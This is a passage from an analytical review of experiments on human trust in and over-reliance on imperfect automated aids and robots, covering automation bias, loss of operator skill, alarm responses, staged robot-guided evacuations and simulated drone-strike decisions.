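*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated teams of five people and five robots over about 33 hours of work. Each simulated person and robot followed a set of rules as they interacted. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times. Trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, in a scenario where the robots were 40 percent reliable and only 33 percent of tasks succeeded. It ended lowest, at 38, when the robots were 90 percent reliable, although those teams completed the most tasks successfully.

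Kalluri concludes that sustained interaction with unreliable automation can inflate trust. But the scenarios didn't start from the same place:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61 | +11 |
| "Optimal" settings | 82% | 50 | 63 | +13 |
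| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | +18 |

The final ranking largely repeats the starting one, and the unreliable robots gained the least trust. When Kalluri varied only reliability, more reliable robots earned more trust, with a correlation of .59. So the striking result is mainly evidence that initial trust persists.

Trust rose slightly even though two tasks in three failed and the rules made a failure count one and a half times as much as a success. The rise must have come largely from something other than task results, probably the status messages that robots sent to people nearby. The simulation shows that giving extra weight to failures doesn't guarantee that trust will fall when a robot performs badly.

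A simulation can show what follows from its rules, including unexpected consequences, but it can't show that real people behave that way. Kalluri compared the model with pooled results from real experiments, and the strength of only four of eight influences on trust fell within the expected range. Starting every scenario at the same level of trust would be a simple way to measure how much the robots themselves contributed.

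### From use to dependence

Everything so far concerns an operator who could still do the job by hand. Organisations can remove that option through a series of decisions that each look sensible.

Suppose six people can search 60 road segments a day by hand, 10 each. With a detector, each can search 30. Headquarters therefore moves two of them elsewhere and plans convoys around the 120 segments the other four can cover. The unit stops drilling manual search because nobody uses it, and new arrivals never learn it. If the detector then fails, the four can search only 40 segments by hand, a third of what the convoys need and fewer than the 60 the unit could search before it had a detector. They will also search less well than their predecessors did.

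Once operators have lost practice, even a fair test may favour a degraded tool. In the earlier example, the team found 37 percent of the bombs with a detector whose hit rate had fallen to 30 percent, while a practised operator alone found 50 percent. But if lack of practice has lowered the unaided rate to 30 percent, the team now finds more bombs with the degraded detector than without it. A commander who compares those two options would be right to keep the detector, although the team finds fewer bombs than it did before the detector arrived.

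Losing skill also affects when an operator decides to take over from a tool. An operator who realises his manual success rate has dropped to 40 percent will keep using a tool he correctly rates at 50 percent. If he still believes he would succeed 70 percent of the time, he will eventually take over and do worse than the tool. This mistake is serious because, as Bainbridge noted, the operator's contribution may become more crucial as control systems become more advanced.

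*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes loss of skill as extensively documented in aviation and medicine, and adds that heavy reliance on decision aids can stop people from developing advanced skill in the first place. Hospital researchers have measured the loss of skill directly. The cuts in staff and the faster tempo, however, are choices that an organisation can avoid. A unit could keep its two extra searchers and its manual drills, but they would take up people and time every day, and the unit would see the benefit only when the detector failed.

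Fear of blame can also lead people to use a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software for predicting reoffending particularly reliable. They preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Better information about the software's errors might not change that preference.

### Mental shortcut or excess trust?

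Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some describe it as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cue instead of making the effort to look for evidence. Others blame excess trust, which can lead people to give the machine too much weight even after looking at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both automation bias and complacency to excess trust, though their explanation also relies heavily on attention.

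The two accounts predict different behavior. If a system labels a bus as a rocket launcher, an operator who takes the shortcut accepts the label without watching the video. An operator with too much trust watches the video, sees what looks like a bus and accepts the label anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case *weak* automation bias and the second *strong*. Both terms apply only when evidence against the machine is within the operator's practical reach, so they exclude errors by people whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to check.

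Evidence supports both accounts. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and committing commission errors. Their earlier work found a strong link, but in a task where the contrary information was easy to see. Effort may matter most when checking is hard, and belief in the machine may matter most when checking is easy.

As evidence of strong automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own earlier assessment. This improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Those 38 cases, about 7 percent of all assisted estimates, are meant to show excess trust.

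Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on the machine's capability, whatever the user's self-confidence. On this view, even if these experts were unsure of themselves, that alone would not make deferring to the AI reasonable. The researchers give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data includes too few gig workers, but defers to it on an applicant with irregular income because it has usually been right. Being unsure would not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

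That reply works for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists. If only the 38 bad changes count as bias, the same act is a mistake or good judgment depending on how it turned out. Across all 67 changes, deferring was slightly worse than not deferring, which is evidence of modest over-trust at most.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is more persuasive. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then received advice before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent of the control group cooperated, compared with 44 percent of those an AI advised to cooperate. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect. The participants had already looked at the evidence, so a failure to look can't explain the result. But the game had low stakes, and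 the experiment gives little idea of how often the same thing happens at work.

The dispute affects which remedies to choose. Making evidence quicker to check, or giving operators fewer other tasks, should help people who don't look at the evidence. These changes will do less for people who look at it and then defer to the machine, which is why Jovchevski and colleagues recommend tools that make users reflect on the machine's advice.

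### Whether calibration is the right aim

Both accounts assume that trust ought to match the machine's capability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply this aim far too widely. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance but had asked it the wrong question.

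Their argument rests on a distinction between *small-world* and *large-world* decisions. In a small-world decision, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as a right answer. In a large-world decision, some of these are unknown or change as people think about the problem. Calibration requires stable goals and a right answer to score the machine against. Trusting an adviser is also only one way of handling uncertainty. The hiker could have waited, turned back or followed a rule about storms, and measuring trust in the tool would not show whether those options were better.

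Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematics alone would not make calibration work for large-world decisions. Other researchers have used statistical decision theory to define reliance precisely, but Benk and Sokol answer that these definitions assume known goals and a known best choice, which large-world decisions lack. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

That concession applies to much of the work that weak autonomous systems do. A road segment either contains a bomb or doesn't, so it makes sense to ask whether an operator trusts the detector too much. Whether to send the convoy at all is a larger question that even perfectly calibrated trust in the detector would not settle. Calibration also helps little once a unit depends on the tool. An operator may know exactly how bad it is and still use it because nobody is left who can do the job by hand.

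Beltrão and colleagues defend calibration as a general aim and recommend moderate-to-high trust. Their evidence comes from surveys of 938 people, who watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments and then rated their trust. The surveys didn't measure how well either system worked, so they can't show how much trust it deserved. The recommended range could easily be too high for a weak system, such as a detector that misses half the bombs.

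## Laboratory experiments with unreliable aids

In the bomb-search example, the detector's value depended on how much less carefully the operator searched after getting it, and the formula assumed a value for this. Experimenters can measure the drop in care by choosing how often an aid errs and comparing people who use it with people who work alone. The task is usually a simplified version of flying, driving or watching a control panel, and the aid signals when something needs attention.

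### The 70 percent threshold

The best-known result is from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who concluded in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* that an aid tends to be worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management* how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70 percent figure. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 experiments, each between people who had an imperfect aid and people who had none. A comparison scored +1 if the aided people did significantly better, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. (A few scored +2 or −2 because one reliability level was significantly better or worse than another that had already scored +1 or −1.) They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it got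 right. The line crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

This scoring ignores the size of the effect. Significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a large harm in a small experiment can score 0 while a trivial one in a big experiment scores −1. Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis using effect sizes, calculated here as the gap between the aided and unaided averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They also dropped seven of the 16 experiments, mostly because they lacked a usable comparison, and added three others. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent.

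This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the new confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect sizes. Only two of the 12 experiments showed any harm from an aid, and the crossing point could not be estimated without them. The same research group ran both, using very similar tasks.

Aids of similar reliability had very different effects, as some of Rein and colleagues' data show:

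| Task on which the researchers measured performance | Aid correct | Other tasks at the same time? | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side task while operating a drone | 64% | Yes | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Visual search | 67% | No | +2.89 to +3.23 |
| Main task in air traffic control | 67% | Yes | +0.07 |
| Side task while flying a helicopter | 70% | Yes | 0 to +0.97 |
| Driving | 71% | No | +1.07 |

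Workload probably explains much of the difference. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, those with the aid did better on average. Where they had several tasks, the aid made performance worse in nine of 15 comparisons, and all nine measured performance on a side task. Wickens and Dixon had also found that reliability mattered more when workload was high. Someone with nothing else to do can check all of the aid's output, so a bad aid does little harm. A busy person has to rely on the aid to know where to look, and may not look at all when it gives no alert. The evidence is thin, since the nine harmful comparisons come from those same two experiments.

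A worse score on the side task that an aid helps with isn't always a loss overall. A pilot who lets a mediocre aid watch the gauges may miss more warnings but fly better. Most of Wickens and Dixon's comparisons measured only the aided task, so they would not show such a gain.

The reliability percentage is also a poor description of an aid. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to put on controllers' main screens. The answer depended on how many safe pairs of aircraft the analysts counted. The software's reliability was above the top of the confidence interval if they credited it for every pair it had correctly ignored, and below the bottom if they gave it no such credit.

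The roadside detector has the same problem. It finds 7 of the 10 bombs and correctly ignores 891 clear segments, so it is right 89.8 percent of the time. When its hit rate falls to 30 percent, it is still right 89.4 percent of the time, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. All three figures are well above the 70 percent threshold. Rein and colleagues looked for thresholds in the hit rate and in the share of alarms that are true, but neither measure predicted whether an aid helped. The false-alarm rate seemed to predict it, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results.

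Both analyses also excluded any aid that had information its user lacked, so participants could always see the raw data and do the job themselves. A metal detector senses what a soldier can't see, so these experiments are no reason to reject a detector that is right less than 70 percent of the time.

### Do people over-rely on imperfect aids?

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the flight simulation with 80 student volunteers that Aviation Today described. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight flights, about 67 minutes in all, 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had an aid that told them when to press. It failed to announce six of the events and gave the wrong instruction on six others.

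| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid failed to announce an event, students missed it about two times in five, while students without the aid almost never missed the same events. When the aid was wrong, students followed it about two times in three. They could have prevented these errors by checking the gauges or map, which they knew to be accurate, so this was over-reliance. Students with the aid still did better overall. The overall scores understate the benefit, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow and lost practically no points on the six events where the aid was wrong. Whether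 the aid was worth having would depend on how much harm a miss would do. If the six unannounced events had been engine fires, five extra correct responses elsewhere would hardly have made up for missing two of them.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82 percent when it was right about 94 percent of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions. They still relied on it too much. Those who felt that it took responsibility off them followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of .66). But the researchers asked about this afterwards, and following the prompts for an hour may well have led students to conclude that watching the gauges was the aid's job.

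In another experiment in the same report, 48 of the 144 students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students who worked alone.

Skitka's aid rarely failed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also tested worse aids in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system missed.

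Consistently mediocre automation can apparently make people inattentive, as excellent automation does, perhaps because people settle on how much to check and stop revising it. The effect disappeared when watching the system was the only task, which fits the pattern in Rein and colleagues' data. The evidence that people checked less is indirect, because the experiment counted the malfunctions they noticed, and people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

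### Do busy people use aids they distrust?

In Daly's US Air Force thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), participants ran a simulated command-and-control post in which an enemy might have tampered with the information. Daly varied how far they could trust the automation and how much they had to do. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but the link was weaker when they were busy. Biros, Daly and Gunsch published the work as a journal article in 2004.

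The link between trust and use would often weaken in this way if overloaded people fell back on an aid they distrusted. It would also weaken if they stopped using an aid they trusted, for instance because they had no time to consult it. Daly cites an earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1996) that favours the first explanation. In that experiment, people used automation more as checking became more demanding, however reliable the information was.

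*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes people relying less on an aid as it gets worse, but still too much. When the aid's reliability is below about 75 percent, they may keep using its advice even when they would do better to ignore it. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' simulator accepted automation more readily when they were busy, and in their case doing so helped.

Being busy is a good reason for an operator to hand over a task, but it also takes away the time needed to check whether the machine is doing the task properly. An experimenter who counts only handovers can't distinguish justified delegation from unchecked reliance.

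### Do false alarms and misses do different damage?

An alarm system can sound when there is no threat (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). Meyer (2001, 2004) therefore distinguished two responses that a general measure of use combines. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no action because it is silent. In the bomb search, compliance is going to look at a flagged segment, and reliance is giving an unflagged one little attention. Meyer expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

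The effects of false alarms and misses are hard to compare because a false alarm interrupts people, while a miss may go unnoticed. Any difference in how people respond could merely reflect which errors they notice. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to raise false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, but people complied more with the aid that missed dangers and relied more on the silence of the aid that raised false alarms.

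This behavior is sensible because an aid that rarely raises false alarms deserves attention when it sounds, even if its silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A questionnaire that asked only how much people trusted the aid would have produced similar ratings for the two aids, and would not have shown that one group was ignoring alarms while the other was keeping a closer watch.

In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid for a side task. Every version of the aid was right 60 percent of the time. One version caught every problem but gave false alarms in 80 percent of the cases where nothing was wrong. Another never gave a false alarm but caught only 20 percent of problems. By Rein and colleagues' calculations, the false alarms did much more harm, with effect sizes of −2.23 and −2.37, against −1.01 and +0.37 for the version that missed most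 problems. One explanation is that people who have heard many false alarms stop believing the aid altogether, so its silence becomes less useful to them too.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, however, found that air traffic controllers performed marginally worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that raised false alarms. A controller who misses a conflict has failed at the main job, while checking a false alarm takes a little time. Neither type of error is likely to be worse in every setting, because the harm depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how likely people are to catch what the aid has missed.

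Manzey and colleagues (2014) measured the cry-wolf effect in a simulated chemical-plant control room. Participants handled alarms alongside another task, and the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When they had no way to check an alarm, most participants either responded to at least nine alarms in ten or ignored at least nine in ten. They ignored that many only when half or fewer of the alarms were true. Far fewer people ignored alarms when they could check them, even when checking took more work. People began to ignore alarms again when the other task became more demanding.

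So the cry-wolf effect arises partly because operators have no quick way to tell a true alarm from a false one. A bomb-disposal team that can check a flagged spot by camera is better placed to avoid the effect than a team that has to send someone on foot, even if their detectors are identical.

Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that just under 10 percent of participants went to extremes. Another pattern in such experiments is *probability matching*, in which people respond to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms are true. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 70 percent are true, responding to all of them is right 70 percent of the time, while responding to a random 70 percent is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With the roadside detector, where 6.6 percent of alarms are true, an operator who matched probabilities would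 skip about 93 percent of the true ones.

Gérard and Manzey (2010) compared how strongly people react to each kind of error. When the share of true alarms fell from 90 to 70 percent, participants followed alarms without checking about 25 percent less. Reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when silence was correct 93 percent of the time instead of 98. False alarms had tripled from 10 to 30 percent of alarms, and errors during silence had risen from 2 to 7 percent, a factor of 3.5. Participants therefore seem more sensitive to misses if the changes are measured in percentage points, but about equally sensitive to both errors if measured by how many times more often the aid was wrong.

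### What happens when an aid gets worse, or fails for the first time?

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) had people classify underwater vessels over 20 blocks of trials, with an aid whose accuracy either stayed at 75 percent or varied between 55 and 95 percent. People's use of the aid rose slowly when it began badly and improved, and fell by a larger amount when it began well and got worse. In a follow-up the next year, with aids that were right 60 or 90 percent of the time, people used the aid too little at first and were slow to correct this. Manzey and colleagues (2012) likewise found that an aid's errors affected behavior more than good experience with it did.

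This roughly matches the operator in the lag example who gives up a degraded tool quickly but undervalues it from then on. It is also fairly encouraging, because people notice and react when a machine gets worse, provided they learn of its errors.

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, an aid that switched between good and bad performance every 10 minutes kept people alert. Intermittent jamming might therefore be less dangerous than a fault that permanently lowers performance, because the changes would keep the operator from settling into a routine. This is only a guess, since no one in that experiment faced a single lasting drop.

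An operator who has not yet seen an aid fail has little reason to expect it to, and even less if the aid is more reliable. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied the harm done by wrong advice in a simulated "sensor to shooter" targeting task, in which 18 participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One kind of aid only organised the information, while three others recommended decisions. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

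Correct advice made people faster. When aids were 80 percent reliable, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrongly organised information did. At 60 percent, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. One plausible reason for the difference at 80 percent is that a recommendation from a mostly reliable aid lets people skip comparing the targets, whereas with organised information they still have to compare them. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information they can inspect instead.

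This complicates a commander's choice between a weak targeting aid and a somewhat better one. The better aid gives wrong advice half as often (20 percent of the time instead of 40), but its users may be less ready to catch the errors. It can still easily be the better choice. It becomes dangerous if stale data or jamming lowers its accuracy to 60 percent and its users keep trusting it as if it were 80 percent accurate.

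After people have seen an aid fail, they often trust it too little. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students expected the aid to be reliable at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was good.

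Explaining why the aid might err changed this. The researchers told some students that the aid looked for humanlike shapes, and that shading from a tree could look like one. These students trusted the aid more and relied on it more, whether or not it deserved it. They had learned a reason for the mistakes but not how many to expect, and simply hearing that errors have a cause seems to make people forgive all of them. This matters when equipment comes with a manufacturer's representative, who can usually give a good explanation for its recent failures. Knowing when the aid errs would be more useful, since a student who knows about tree shadows can distrust the aid's "soldier" verdicts in woodland and accept them in the open.

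Unlike Dzindolet's students, Skitka's kept following their aid after seeing it make mistakes, though both groups underrated their aids. Workload may again explain the difference, since Skitka's students were steering at the same time, while Dzindolet's had only the photographs to look at.

### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, which is long enough for people to stop checking an aid but far too short for them to forget how to do the job or for an organisation to reassign the staff who could do it. They therefore provide almost no evidence about dependence. One of the longer experiments, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), lasted two or four days, still a small part of a deployment. Participants ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. They followed the aid increasingly as the experiment went on, and it made no difference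 whether the researchers had initially described it as better or worse than it was.

The choice of participants also limits these findings. Of the 12 experiments that Rein and colleagues analysed, only three relied entirely on pilots, experienced drivers or certified controllers. Most of the others used students. Skitka's students took part to meet a course requirement and lost nothing if they made a mistake. Professionals may well be more careful. The certified controllers in Rein and colleagues' data did no worse with imperfect aids than without them, and the pathology experts whom Rosbach and colleagues tested seldom gave up their own view for a worse one. But the pathology result also counts estimates on which the AI was right, and the experts had no second task, such as steering, while they examined their slides.

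Researchers also make aids fail often because they need failures to study. The aid in Skitka's experiment erred about once every five and a half minutes. An airliner's autopilot errs far less often, and people who almost never see an error probably check much less than these students did. The rate may be about right for the weak machines that soldiers use, such as a bad robot in Iraq.

Laboratory experiments don't represent the rarity of real targets well. Among the aids for which Rein and colleagues could calculate how often alarms were true, the lowest rate was 23 percent. Manzey's alarms were true at least 10 percent of the time. For the deminers in Cambodia, about one alarm in 2,200 was true. No one can run an experiment in which a student waits through 2,200 alarms for a real one, and it isn't safe to assume that people would treat such alarms as if they were only slightly less reliable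 than those in the laboratory.

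## Experiments that simulate killing and emergencies

Participants in most laboratory experiments lose nothing by following a bad aid. Real danger might make people more careful, because mistakes do more harm, or less careful, because they are frightened and short of time. Researchers can't put volunteers in real danger, so they stage emergencies or ask people to imagine that lives depend on their answers.

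### A robot guide in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, where they expected to read an article and fill out a survey. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot navigated badly on the way. A hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room and around in circles, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

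The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its emergency sign lit up, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. A doorway marked with exit signs was also nearby, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* All 26 participants followed the robot.

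In other versions, the robot stopped moving and a researcher said it had broken down, or it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Even when it pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in. R&D World reported that across all versions, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 left by the marked exit.

The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. A reader of *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016), which discussed the experiment, suggested instead that the robot was standing in for the researchers who had told people to follow it. This is a strong objection because the volunteers had agreed to follow the robot that day and nobody had told them to stop. They could also reasonably assume that a university would keep them safe whichever exit they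 used.

Comparing the robot with other guides would help separate trust in the robot from trust in the researchers. Schneier wondered how the robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. If people followed an arrow taped to the wall just as readily, the result would be weak evidence about trust in robots.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), three members of the original team, note in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an observer may attribute a decision to trust when the person saw no other option or felt social pressure. They also describe an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video. People don't simply follow the crowd, though. In a simulated evacuation that Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) describe in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations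 during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, a robot's explanations made people more likely to follow it when the crowd was going another way.

### The same choice with money or survival at stake

The staged fire had no low-stakes version, so it can't show whether danger made people more or less careful. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) came closer to testing this in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. They asked online workers to find the exit of a virtual maze twice and let them choose each time whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, a slow exit reduced a $1 bonus. In the other, they described the maze as a building in an emergency and told people they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

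Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The second-round figures below cover only people who used the robot in the first round.

| | Bonus at stake | "Survival" at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot in the first round | 90 of 106 | 90 of 129 |
| Used it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Used it again after bad guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
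| Said they trusted it after bad guidance | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

People were more careful when "survival" was at stake than when money was. Fewer used the robot at first, and some said they didn't want their lives to depend on a machine. They were also quicker to stop using it after it failed. Trust after a failure was about the same in both experiments, so the difference was in whether people acted on their distrust. Of the 42 people who went back to a bad robot with money at stake, 20 did not say they trusted it, compared with 10 of the 31 who went back with survival at stake.

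The experiments differed in more than their stakes. The emergency robot had waving arms and a sign. The time limits also differed: people who took between 60 and 90 seconds could still earn part of the bonus in the non-emergency experiment, but died in the simulated emergency. Following a bad robot was therefore somewhat worse in the emergency, so people had more reason to stop following it.

How much danger the participants felt is also doubtful. Eight people in the emergency version went back to a bad robot because they thought it did better than they would alone, which is the usual reason for accepting a weak tool. But 13 went back out of curiosity, which few people would do in a burning building.

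The results also apply only to failures that people recognise. In a pilot study, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall, and participants didn't realise it had failed. The researchers left these failures out of the main experiments because they took too long or confused people, but they could be the most dangerous ones outside an experiment.

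### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether a drone should fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Each image had a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants identified the missing symbol and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again and decided whether to fire.

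The robot's opinions were random, although participants didn't know this. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Participants didn't find out during the task whether their answers were right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike. They also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing wasn't a safe choice.

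| | 135 students in the laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications that people reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on killing that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice therefore changed most of the decisions it contradicted and made people much less accurate. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though its agreement was random.

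Switching answers made sense given what the online participants believed about the robot. They rated its ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If two judges make independent errors and disagree on a question with two possible answers, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was better at the task when they had almost no evidence for it.

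Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time, but this would have been hard. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have agreed with a typical student in about 8 of the 12 rounds, and the random one agreed in 6. Someone who felt they were only guessing would expect even a perfect robot to agree half the time, and average confidence in the first answers was only about 55 out of 100. So these experiments show that people give a lot of weight to the advice of a machine with no track record, but not that they will keep following a machine they know to be bad.

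How the robot appeared and communicated made little difference. The students changed their identifications as often when a life-sized robot was in the room as when one was projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9 percent of the identifications contradicted by a humanoid robot that talked and made facial expressions. The figure was 68.9 percent for a plain machine that talked and 65.1 percent for one that only displayed its verdict in a text box. The talking robots put some pressure on people, for example by repeating their disagreement or thanking someone for changing their mind, but this can't explain most of the reversals, because people reversed nearly as often with the text box.

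Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were relying at least partly on its competence, not just deferring to authority. That is plausible, but participants rated the robot after the task, and those who had just followed it 12 times may have rated it more highly to justify having done so.

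In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse their judgment when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people might resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. But neither experiment included a version of the task with harmless consequences, so they can't show whether thinking about deaths made people rely on the robot more or less. The researchers also say that the task wasn't particularly stressful and didn't resemble real military procedures.

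### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Respondents completed five practice rounds, in which they learned whether they were right, and then ten real rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

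In most of the real rounds, respondents gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser, an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. They see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, beginners avoid AI, people who know a little rely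 on it too much, and people who know a lot judge better when to use it.

However, the curve counts all switches the same, whether from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Another result is better evidence about judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

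The top of the curve is also based on few respondents. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was close to 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The 16 percent is therefore an estimate for people the survey hardly included. The rise from 20 to 25 percent is better supported, but small.

Most respondents were also bad at the task. On average, they got 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Random advice could hardly make such people less accurate, and they had good reason to want help. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent of the time for those who got none right. This fits Lee's finding that people rely on automation less when they are confident in their own ability.

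### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn assumed that the public would approach this task much as military personnel do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same experiment to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets came from a required international relations course, and 45 percent of those invited finished the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken part in the nine-country survey in 2022.

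The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer from a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average score on the index of AI background | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
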